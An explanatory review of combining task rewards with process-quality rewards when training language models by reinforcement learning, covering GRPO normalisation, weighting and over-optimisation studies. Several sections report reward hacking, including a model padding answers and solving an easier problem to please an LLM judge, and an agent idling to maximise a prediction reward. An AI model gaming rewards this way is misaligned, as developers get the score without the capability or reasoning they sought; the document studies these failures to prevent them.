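# Combining a task reward with a process-quality reward in reinforcement learning: fixed weights, changing weights and over-optimisation

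## Task rewards, process-quality rewards and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text, mostly to improve its mathematics, programming and tool use. The score usually depends on the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Many researchers now add a second score for the quality of the work that led to the result, such as the soundness of the reasoning. The weight given to the second score matters because that score is only an approximate measure of good work, and a model trained hard on it can learn to score well while its real performance gets worse.

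### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every possible next token and samples one at random from those probabilities. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next token from the prompt and the text so far. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. Because the sampling is random, ten rollouts of the same problem will usually differ, and some may succeed where others fail. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives zero reward for every intermediate token and a single reward at the end.

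Training then changes the model's parameters according to each rollout's *advantage*, which is its reward measured against a baseline. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The baseline is needed because one more success carries little information if the model already solves the problem nearly every time.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. Shao and colleagues did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another:

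Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and every token of that rollout receives the advantage Aᵢ. Suppose four rollouts of a maths problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct rollout would have an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantages depend on comparison within the group. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per prompt.

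Two devices restrain the updates. Clipping limits a single update: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no extra gain. The *KL penalty* limits the total distance from the starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over text that the policy itself writes, of log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability of the text under the current policy and π_ref its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. With κ for the strength of the penalty (papers usually write β), training maximises

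expected reward − κ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token. GRPO subtracts it directly from the training objective, which keeps it out of the advantage. Shao and colleagues set κ to 0.04. Some recent work on mathematical reasoning, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits the penalty. Without it, the policy can drift as far as the length of training allows, which leaves the run less protected against over-optimisation if part of the reward is unreliable.

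### What a task reward leaves out

The *task reward* scores the final result. In mathematics a program compares the answer with a known solution, and in coding it runs the tests. These checks take little compute and their results are hard to dispute. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the checks need problems with accessible answers, and that many of them give feedback only once, at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

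That makes the signal sparse. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that under GRPO with a task reward alone, every step of a rollout gets the same advantage. If a 40-step solution goes wrong at step 38, GRPO penalises all 40 steps, including the 37 correct ones. Hard problems make this worse, because a group in which every rollout fails (an *all-fail group*) provides no learning signal.

A second complaint is that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound derivation. According to *FaithRL* (2026), training therefore reinforces flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and discourages careful reasoning that ends in an arithmetic slip. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how common the lucky cases are. They had Qwen3-32B check the correct rollouts of three language models, and it marked between 20% and 40% of them as containing an invalid step. When they trained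 Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a task reward, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed near 30%. In a further trial they treated flawed successes as failures, and the model improved more slowly at first but ended with better results on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. They suggest that shortcuts help a weak model get started but hold back a stronger one.

The exact percentages depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical as judges and object to trivial flaws such as an unsimplified fraction. But the gain on AIME is measured by correct answers, so the judge's opinion of the reasoning cannot have inflated it.

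Some researchers want better reasoning for a different purpose, so that people can trust the written explanation. *RFEval* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after the main training can make reasoning less faithful, with correct answers attached to incoherent traces. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines faithfulness as agreement between the written steps and the computation that produced the answer. By this definition, correct reasoning can still be unfaithful if it was made up to fit the answer, and persuasive reasoning may be neither correct nor faithful. The same survey reports that training on outcomes alone did better than training with reward models that score the reasoning on one narrow test, whether a model admits that a planted hint influenced it, so rewarding steps that look good does not necessarily make them faithful.

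### Ways to measure process quality

A *process-quality reward*, or process reward for short, scores the steps, reasoning or conduct of a rollout. The most direct kind compares the steps with labelled reference steps. Yang and colleagues mention rewards that compare the structure of generated code with that of a reference solution. Ding and colleagues used a reference check to train the small critic that finds flawed rollouts. The critic earns a reward for the right verdict, but loses |t̂ − t*|/n when it spots a flawed solution and places the error at step t̂ of n instead of the labelled step t*. Such checks depend on the quality of their references, and may give a low score to a valid solution that takes a different route.

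A *process reward model* (PRM) replaces the reference with a learned judgement. It takes the problem and the steps so far and scores the next step. Human annotators can supply its training labels, as they did for the PRM800K dataset. A cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. A human label usually records whether the step is correct, while the count estimates how likely the step is to lead to success. The two can differ because a model may well recover from a wrong step. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that count-based labels are often inferior to human ones.

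An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score the rollout, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric). It needs no step-level training data and can assess things that no answer key covers, such as whether an agent looked up a fact before relying on it. Yang and colleagues list its known weaknesses: sensitivity to the order of the candidates, a bias towards long answers, and unreliability on complex factual matters. Semantic scores take even less compute. They turn pieces of text into vectors and measure how close each step is to the question (relevance) or to the previous step (coherence), so a false statement can score well on both if it is fluent and on topic.

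PRMs have the longest record of the four, and their results are mixed. Liu and colleagues conclude from direct comparisons that PRMs often beat whole-answer reward models at choosing among candidate solutions when reliable step scores are available. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where whole-answer rewards can do better and PRMs may lead to severe reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is noisy scores, which result from too little step-level annotation. The same noise also does more harm in training than in choosing among solutions, because each update moves the policy towards whatever the PRM scores too highly.

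### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* is training on an imperfect measure past the point where a higher score still means better real performance. Researchers had often noticed it in language models before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it would take an enormous number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the results, a tenth of them held back for validation, supplied the data for smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO on a proxy's score alone and measured the policy's performance with the gold model.

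The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score as a function of distance fitted the form

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

where π_init is the policy before training, R is the gain over its score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The gain there is β times d, and it is gone entirely at log d = α/β, which is e times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. To take invented numbers, if α were three times β, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of about 55 and return to its starting level at about 403. Gao and colleagues warn that the form probably fails very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.

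Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so their peaks came later and were higher. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting ordinary noise in the proxy, which wastes part of the training effort, and β as mostly reflecting the proxy's failure on unfamiliar text. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well beyond the point where length helps. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

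Improving the proxy reward helped more than strengthening the KL penalty. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues thought this result might be sensitive to their settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the preference labels to make it more realistic. With a single proxy, preventing the decline required a penalty weight of 0.2, which markedly reduced performance. With five proxies, combined by taking the lowest score or subtracting a term for their disagreement, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

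The curve also appears in methods that train the policy directly from preference pairs, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that Gao's form had half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Letting the KL divergence go far beyond log M therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.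 Without label noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. The gain grows slowly with more data, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Their experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so it remains open whether the formula holds for a policy in training.

In all four studies, the learned preference signal was the only optimisation target. Adding a task reward should discourage drift that makes the answers worse, because such drift lowers the task reward. It does not protect the quality of the reasoning in the same way, because the task reward does not measure it.

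### The combined objective

The simplest way to join the two rewards is a weighted sum:

R = R_task + λ · R_process

The number λ is the *process weight*. Some methods compute an advantage from each reward and add those instead. If both rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.2, a perfect process with a wrong answer earns 0.2, well below the 1 that a correct answer earns with the worst possible process. With λ at 1.5 the order reverses and the policy does better to be elegant and wrong. (How the training method normalises the rewards can alter what a given λ does.)

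A *fixed weight* keeps λ constant throughout training. A *scheduled weight* changes λ with the training step by a rule set in advance, such as a steady decline to zero. An *adaptive weight* recomputes λ during training from measurements from the run, such as success rates, rewards or gradients. Yang and colleagues observe that current practice for balancing several objectives "typically resorts to fixed weighted sums".

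Under GRPO, even a fixed weight can have a changing effect, because an answer's advantage depends on the mean reward of its group. Ding and colleagues give a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, and subtract λ = 1 from a correct answer with flawed reasoning, which leaves it at 0. Early in training, a group of eight might contain one correct answer with sound reasoning, one with flawed reasoning and six wrong answers. The mean is −0.625, so the correct answer with flawed reasoning has a positive advantage and training reinforces it. Later, the group might contain five correct answers with sound reasoning, one with flawed reasoning and two wrong answers. The mean is now +0.375, so that kind of answer has a negative advantage, although its reward and λ are unchanged.

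## Putting the two rewards on a common scale

Whether a process weight (λ) of 0.5 makes the process reward count half as much as the task reward depends on when the rewards are normalised. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, and a developer with two rewards can do this once, after adding them, or separately for each reward before adding them. The two procedures produce different advantages from the same rollouts and the same λ, and one can reinforce a failed attempt when the other does not.

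### One group of rollouts, normalised two ways

Take four rollouts of one problem. The first reaches the right answer by poor reasoning, and the other three fail with increasingly good reasoning. Their task rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their process scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and λ is 0.5. (The calculations in this section use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The earlier GRPO example divided by the number itself, which made its advantages about 15% larger.)

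Adding the two rewards before normalising gives totals of 1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. The advantages are +1.47, −0.73, −0.49 and −0.24. Training reinforces the correct answer and discourages all three failures, the best-reasoned one least.

Normalising the two rewards separately turns the task rewards into +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the process scores into −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16. Adding half of each process value to the task value gives +0.92, −0.69, −0.31 and +0.08. The fourth total is positive, so training now makes that rollout slightly more likely even though it failed.

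A line of algebra explains the difference. Write T and P for a rollout's task and process rewards, T̄ and P̄ for the group means, and σ_T and σ_P for the standard deviations. Separate normalisation gives

A = (T − T̄)/σ_T + λ(P − P̄)/σ_P = (1/σ_T) · [(T − T̄) + λ(σ_T/σ_P)(P − P̄)]

The bracket is an ordinary weighted sum with a process weight of λσ_T/σ_P. In the example, separate normalisation nearly doubles the weight, from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5/0.258, or about 0.97. The fourth rollout gets a positive advantage once λ passes 0.43 under separate normalisation, but only once it passes 0.83 if the rewards are added before normalisation. Because σ_T and σ_P are calculated within each group, the process weight changes from one problem to the next.

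Normalising the rewards separately prevents their units from affecting the advantages. Suppose the same judge marked out of 10, so that the scores became 2, 4, 6 and 8. Adding the rewards before normalising, with λ at 0.5, would give totals of 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the only correct answer would fall below the mean. Separate normalisation would give the same advantages as before. But it also ignores the size of the original differences. If the four scores were 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, the advantages would still be the same, including the +0.08 for a failure, although a gap of 0.03 may be only noise in the judge. Adding first would give the correct answer +1.50 and the failures between −0.51 and −0.49.

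### Why λ cancels when every rollout fails

Now suppose the first rollout also fails, so that all four have failed. With a λ of 0.5, adding the rewards before normalising gives totals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and advantages of −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16. Cutting λ to 0.05 makes both the totals and their standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. If the rewards are normalised separately, the task part is zero and the process part scales with λ. The advantages are then ±0.58 and ±0.19 at a λ of 0.5, and a tenth of that at 0.05.

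Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, states the result for normalising once as a proposition. In an all-fail group every rollout has the same task reward C, so rollout i has a total of Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ, where sᵢ is its process score. The mean is C + λs̄ and the standard deviation is λσ_s. GRPO code usually adds a tiny constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which gives

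Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ_s + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄) / σ_s, as long as λσ_s is much larger than ε

Lowering λ therefore has almost no effect on these groups until λσ_s is about as small as ε. A developer who picks a very small λ as a precaution gets a process reward that hardly matters in mixed groups and decides everything in all-fail groups. Those groups are most common where the task is hard and the policy is still weak. (The cancellation also undermines a gradual decay of the weight, which a later section takes up.)

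The same algebra holds when every rollout succeeds, but an imperfect process reward should do less damage in that case because every answer it can favour is at least correct.

### The Dark Room experiments

Wang tested the consequences in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent has up to 50 steps and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicts features of what it will observe next, such as its location, and a program checks the prediction. The process reward at step t is λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), where Φ_t is the accuracy of the prediction and λ is 0.1. Over an episode these rewards add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), which is at most 0.1. A reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, but these runs did not meet them because the accuracy depends on the policy's own predictions.

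Wang trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using groups of four rollouts and a prediction reward that totalled 0.1 beside a success reward of 10. All three ended with zero success. In the revised version of the study, success first reached zero at step 30 of 150 for the 1.7B model, step 85 for the 4B model and step 65 for the 8B model. By then the predictions were perfect and the episodes ran to the 50-step limit. A replay showed that the collapsed 1.7B model had managed this by visiting few locations (1.25 per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size) and mostly repeating its previous action. It also made far fewer invalid moves than the healthy model, so a developer watching only its conduct would have thought it had improved. The study takes its title from the old puzzle of why a mind that tries to minimise surprise does not simply sit in a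 dark room.

The collapse is self-reinforcing. In an all-fail group, the prediction reward alone determines which rollouts are reinforced, and it is higher for familiar places and repeated actions. Rollouts that stick to these solve fewer tasks, which produces more all-fail groups. In two follow-up runs that logged the share of all-fail groups, it rose to 100% and stayed there as success reached zero. The advantages in these groups were as large as ±5 to ±9, compared with about ±0.1 without the division. They could be this large because the training code normalised the rewards of up to 200 individual steps together; four values alone could not produce them. A run with λ reduced to 0.01 had almost the same maximum (±7.3 against ±7.2) and also collapsed.

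Wang then changed one setting in the 4B run so that GRPO still subtracted the group mean but no longer divided by the standard deviation. Success rose from 0% to 51.6%, compared with 52.6% for a control with the same setting and no prediction reward. Removing the division therefore made the prediction reward harmless, but the results give no evidence that the reward helped. Another run kept the division and instead discarded groups in which every attempt failed. It ended at 39.6%, about ten points below ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward, probably because it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step.

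Further runs suggest that the division within the group causes the collapse. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps and keeps the division, collapsed. PPO did not, and neither did REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch of problems. The 4B model also collapsed on WebShop, a simulated shopping task that gives partial credit, where its success rate was 1.0% with the prediction reward and 60.4% without it. Strict all-fail groups do not form on WebShop, but partial scores that lie close together are apparently enough to cause collapse, because the process reward can then supply most of the spread in the group's rewards. Removing the division brought success back to 59.4%.

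The prediction reward harmed training in two ways, and a run with random scores of the same variance helps to separate them. The policy could not influence the random scores, and success fell to 23.4% but never got stuck at zero. Amplified noise was therefore enough to damage training, but the complete collapse required a reward that the policy could learn to exploit.

Moving the predictions out of the reward gave mixed results. The task reward stayed the same, and an additional loss term trained the model directly on the correct predictions. At 4B, this raised average success from 44.1% to 59.5% over three random seeds, but shuffled or random target text worked at least as well, so the information in the predictions cannot explain the gain. At 8B, success fell to zero in two of the three seeds.

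Wang is the study's only author, and most of its comparisons rest on one seed. The first version had one seed per run. The revision covers 74 runs and adds a second seed for the 4B collapse and two more for the 4B baseline. It also corrects an early claim that the prediction reward helped before it did harm, because no early peak beat the baseline on a fuller evaluation. All the main runs used Qwen3 models, one kind of process reward and about a quarter of the usual training budget. These limits do not affect the cancellation of λ, which follows from algebra, but how often the cancellation ruins a run does depend on the setup. An agent can pass the study's prediction check by staying put, and a careful judge of reasoning would probably be harder to satisfy.

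### Separate normalisation in GDPO

Separate normalisation seems the obvious repair, since it gives λ back its effect in all-fail groups. Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed it for training with several rewards under the name GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. With K rewards and a weight w_k for each, its central step is

Aᵢ = Σ_k w_k · (r_{i,k} − mean_k) / std_k

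where the mean and standard deviation of each reward come from the same group.

Normalising each reward separately removes the problem of units and also preserves distinctions that normalising only the total would lose. In a group of two rollouts with both weights at 1, the totals are 0 and 1 if one rollout earns nothing and the other earns only the task reward. If the better rollout also earns a full process reward, the totals are 0 and 2. Normalising the totals gives ±0.71 in both cases. Normalising each reward before adding them gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so a rollout that is better on both rewards moves the policy further.

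Wang tried this recipe on the ALFWorld prediction reward, and it prevented the collapse but did not restore normal performance. On a 140-game evaluation, the two seeds reached 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward on the same seeds. The size of the process advantage does not explain the shortfall, because it was smaller here (about 0.07) than in the harmless run without division (about 0.1). Wang attributes the shortfall to dividing the process reward by its own standard deviation, which keeps stretching small differences to the full size that λ allows, even after the predictions have become nearly alike. Without the division, the pressure from the process reward fades as the differences shrink. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the collapse because the gaps are much smaller and the confidence intervals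 overlap with those of the baseline.

### PAPO: comparing only correct answers

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) also normalise the two rewards separately, but they compare process scores only among correct answers. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scores mathematical reasoning 1 if it is fully correct, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions and 0 if it has fatal flaws. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on groups of eight rollouts, without a KL penalty, and tracked its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

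With the task reward alone, accuracy peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. With the rubric score as the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. The answers then grew longer, because the judge gave higher scores to answers that looked thorough. Between steps 600 and 700, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% while the training reward approached its maximum. In all three answers sampled for one hard problem, the collapsed model started on the question, abandoned it partway and solved the same easy vector exercise instead. The judge evidently rewarded this kind of answer even though its prompt included a reference solution.

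Multiplying the two rewards pays nothing for a wrong answer, however good its reasoning looks. It prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, hardly above the task reward alone. PAPO reached 51.3%. It computes

A = A_task + A_process

where A_task is the usual GRPO advantage over the whole group, and A_process is the process score normalised among the correct rollouts. A_process is zero for every wrong answer, and for the whole group if fewer than two answers are correct.

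Tan and colleagues emphasise that PAPO can still learn from groups in which every answer is correct. Under the task reward alone, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while under PAPO it was about 44%. This helps explain why PAPO outperforms the task reward alone, but not why it outperforms multiplying the two rewards. When every answer is correct, the product equals the process score, and normalising it gives the same advantages as PAPO. The difference between the two methods must therefore start in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

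Suppose six answers in a group of eight are correct, and the judge gives five of them 1 and the sixth 0.5. Multiplying the two rewards gives the sixth answer an advantage of −0.41. PAPO gives it −1.50, close to the −1.62 of a wrong answer. (Tan and colleagues report a minimum of about −1.49 among correct answers in their runs.) PAPO therefore penalises small flaws heavily when most of the group is right, which is useful if the judge has found a real flaw and harmful if it has not.

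The judge's scores matched the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 correct answers. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the answers came from the base model and we don't know how well the judge scores a policy that has trained against it for a thousand steps. The controls are more informative because they measure the trained model's accuracy. In the matched runs, final accuracy was 43.0% with the task reward alone and 49.7% with PAPO. It was 37.4% when Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's score with a random number on the same three levels. Rewarding length among correct answers raised accuracy to 47.0% early on, but it ended at 40.5%. Normalising length over the whole group, which let wrong answers earn credit for it, reduced accuracy to 1.7%. These results show that what the judge measures matters. Restricting the comparison to correct answers appears to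 prevent the worst failures, but not to make a poor measure useful.

Normalising the rubric score over all eight answers lowered accuracy less, from 51.3% to 49.6% on OlympiadBench. This was a mild test because every wrong answer received a process score of 0, so good reasoning could not give a failed attempt a positive advantage, as it does in the four-rollout example.

In a later round with three seeds, five model configurations and six benchmarks, PAPO did better in 28 of 30 comparisons. Tan and colleagues have not tried it on agents that use tools or act over many turns. It would also do little for an agent that rarely succeeds. In the four-rollout example, only one answer is correct, so the process part is zero and the advantages come from the task reward alone. When every rollout in a group fails, PAPO gives no learning signal, which is why it avoids the failure that Wang describes.

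### ReNorm: subtracting a constant

Both GDPO and PAPO divide by a standard deviation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, shift the rewards instead. They trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns, where no answer key exists for the individual searches. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scores each step from 0 to 1 against a set of principles. Their method, ReNorm, copies the task reward to every step and subtracts the average of each reward:

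r_t = (p_t − μ) + (o − π)

where p_t is the process score of step t, o is the task reward (0 or 1), and μ and π are the two averages. In practice they assume that both averages are one half, so that r_t = p_t + o − 1. The last token of the answer receives the task reward itself.

If each rollout in the four-rollout example had one scored step, the rewards would be +0.2, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. No step of a failed attempt can earn a positive reward, and no step of a successful one can earn a negative reward. Xu and colleagues value this property because it stops the policy from earning process credit on failed attempts. The property results from subtracting exactly 1, the highest possible process score, and would not hold if the averages were estimated accurately. If only 10% of attempts succeeded and the average process score were 0.5, centring would subtract 0.6, and a step scored 0.8 in a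 failed attempt would earn +0.2.

A negative reward also does not guarantee a negative advantage. Xu and colleagues use PPO, which compares the rewards with a learned prediction. If the prediction is −0.6 and the step earns −0.2, training can still reinforce the step. Under GRPO the constant cancels, because subtracting 1 from every total also lowers the mean by 1. This leaves the plain sum with λ at 1, which gives the best-reasoned failure in the four-rollout example an advantage of about +0.15.

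Xu and colleagues report that combining the rewards without ReNorm made training severely unstable. Their full method improved on earlier reinforcement learning methods by up to 15% on average, in relative terms, and on methods without reinforcement learning by up to 28%. These comparisons change both the step judge and the normalisation, so the gains cannot be attributed to the normalisation alone. The judge correctly assessed 61.3% of the steps in the team's own test set, compared with 59.0% before fine-tuning. With scores that noisy, tying each step to the final answer may matter more than the exact form of the normalisation.

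### Choosing where to normalise

Under GRPO, the example gives the following advantages, again with λ = 0.5 for every method except PAPO, which uses a weight of 1.

| Method | One success, three failures | Four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | +1.47, −0.73, −0.49, −0.24 | −1.16, −0.39, +0.39, +1.16 |
| Add, then subtract the mean only | +0.60, −0.30, −0.20, −0.10 | −0.15, −0.05, +0.05, +0.15 |
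| Normalise separately over the group | +0.92, −0.69, −0.31, +0.08 | −0.58, −0.19, +0.19, +0.58 |
| PAPO | +1.50, −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding the rewards and then normalising the sum requires no change to standard GRPO code, and it preserves the relative sizes of the raw rewards as long as the task rewards in a group differ. It suits tasks on which most groups contain both successes and failures. On hard tasks it is the riskiest of the four methods, and reducing λ does not make it safer.

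Subtracting only the mean keeps λ meaningful in every group, so it is the safer way to add a process reward when success is rare. However, it requires the two rewards to have comparable units, and groups whose rewards vary little will change the policy less. The smaller changes may be a disadvantage, since Wang cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that dividing by the standard deviation improved convergence on reasoning problems. In ALFWorld, though, GRPO without the division did at least as well as ordinary GRPO even when there was no process reward.

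Separate normalisation over the whole group makes most sense when several rewards come in different units and all of them are trustworthy. It needs a smaller λ than adding first would whenever the process scores vary less than the task rewards, as they do here. A developer can check this before training by sampling some groups and counting how many failed attempts come out with a positive advantage. (Some adaptive methods go further and set the weight from the measured variance.)

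PAPO has the best results of the four for a process reward that improves accuracy, although nearly all of its training evidence comes from mathematics. It needs a policy that already solves a fair share of its problems and a judge that can tell correct answers apart by the quality of their reasoning. If the policy almost always fails a task, PAPO offers no improvement over the task reward alone, and subtracting the mean is the better-supported way to let the process reward contribute.

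## Choosing a fixed weight

Once the two rewards share a scale, the process weight λ determines how far good process can make up for a wrong answer. Take a correct attempt with task reward T_c and process score P_c, and a wrong attempt with T_w and P_w. Under R = T + λP, the wrong attempt scores higher when

λ(P_w − P_c) > T_c − T_w

A wrong attempt can earn a higher total reward than a correct one if λ, the weight on the process score, is too large. With task rewards of 1 for the correct attempt and 0 for the wrong one, and process scores of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, this happens once λ exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If process scores range from 0 to 1, the worst case is a correct attempt that scores 0 and a wrong one that scores 1. A λ below 1 therefore keeps every correct attempt above every wrong one.

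*Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit in training robot policies. The reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, plus λ times a score for clean execution, such as avoiding collisions. With λ at 0.2, failures score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2.

The limit ensures only that correct attempts score higher than failed ones. In the earlier four-rollout example, the best-reasoned failure had a positive advantage once λ passed 0.83, half the value at which it would outscore the correct answer. In a group where every attempt fails, there is no correct attempt to outrank it. Deng and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward of the other rollouts without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a small λ has only a small effect in those groups.

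A λ above the limit does harm only if wrong attempts actually earn high process scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PRMs can systematically over-reward attempts whose steps look coherent but whose final answer is wrong. A stricter process measure can allow a much larger weight, as the experiment on small models below suggests.

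### Summed scores and the two ways of writing the weight

The limit of 1 assumes that the process score is an average over steps. If the two attempts above had ten steps each and the developer summed the step scores, the process scores would be 2 and 8, and the limit would fall from 1.67 to 1/6, or about 0.17. If the wrong attempt had 40 steps of the same quality, its score would be 32 and the limit would be about 0.03. The policy determines the number of steps, so a λ that was safe at the start of training can become unsafe as attempts grow longer. With summed scores, λ is guaranteed to be safe only if it is below 1/n, where n is the maximum number of steps allowed.

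*OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sums step rewards in a way that limits their total, however many steps the agent takes. The agent answers questions by searching for evidence. After each search, the same model tries to answer from the evidence gathered so far, and the step earns α times the change in the answer's score since the previous step. If γ_t is the score after search t, the rewards for T searches add up to α(γ_T − γ_0), which cannot exceed α.

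Papers also write the weight in two ways. Besides T + λP, many use a mixture wP + (1 − w)T, in which the two weights add up to 1. Taking out the factor 1 − w gives

wP + (1 − w)T = (1 − w) · [T + (w/(1 − w)) · P]

The mixture ranks attempts exactly as the sum does when λ = w/(1 − w). A w of 0.3 corresponds to a λ of 0.43, 0.5 to 1, 0.8 to 4 and 0.9 to 9. The general limit of λ = 1 becomes w = 0.5, so a weight of 0.8 is below the limit if it is λ but far above it if it is w. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 − w, so the advantages are also the same. Without that division, the factor shrinks the updates and acts like a lower learning rate.

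### A sweep from task reward to process reward

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested the full range of weights in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. Each run used GRPO with five rollouts per problem and lasted 580 steps.

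Their process reward is the proportion of steps whose calculation matches the worked solution, with a penalty when an attempt has more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution. They used a mixture of this reward and the task reward. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions, but assessed the reasoning in only some of the settings, using 45 questions split equally between easy, medium and hard.

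| Process share w | Equivalent λ | Accuracy | Logically valid traces | Deviation from reference length | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 33.13% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| 0 (task reward only) | 0 | 53.75% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 49.30% | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57.40% | – | – | – |
| 0.9 | 9 | 61.10% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| 1 (process reward only) | no task reward | 63.73% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |

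The process reward alone gave the best accuracy and the worst reasoning. The reasoning was probably poor because this reward checks numbers one step at a time. An attempt can repeat a calculation, contradict itself or digress and still contain the numbers in the worked solution, and the process-only model often wrote long traces like this. The reward can still improve accuracy because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer, so rewarding matching steps also rewards the correct result. It also gives partial credit, which helps a weak model on problems where all five rollouts fail.

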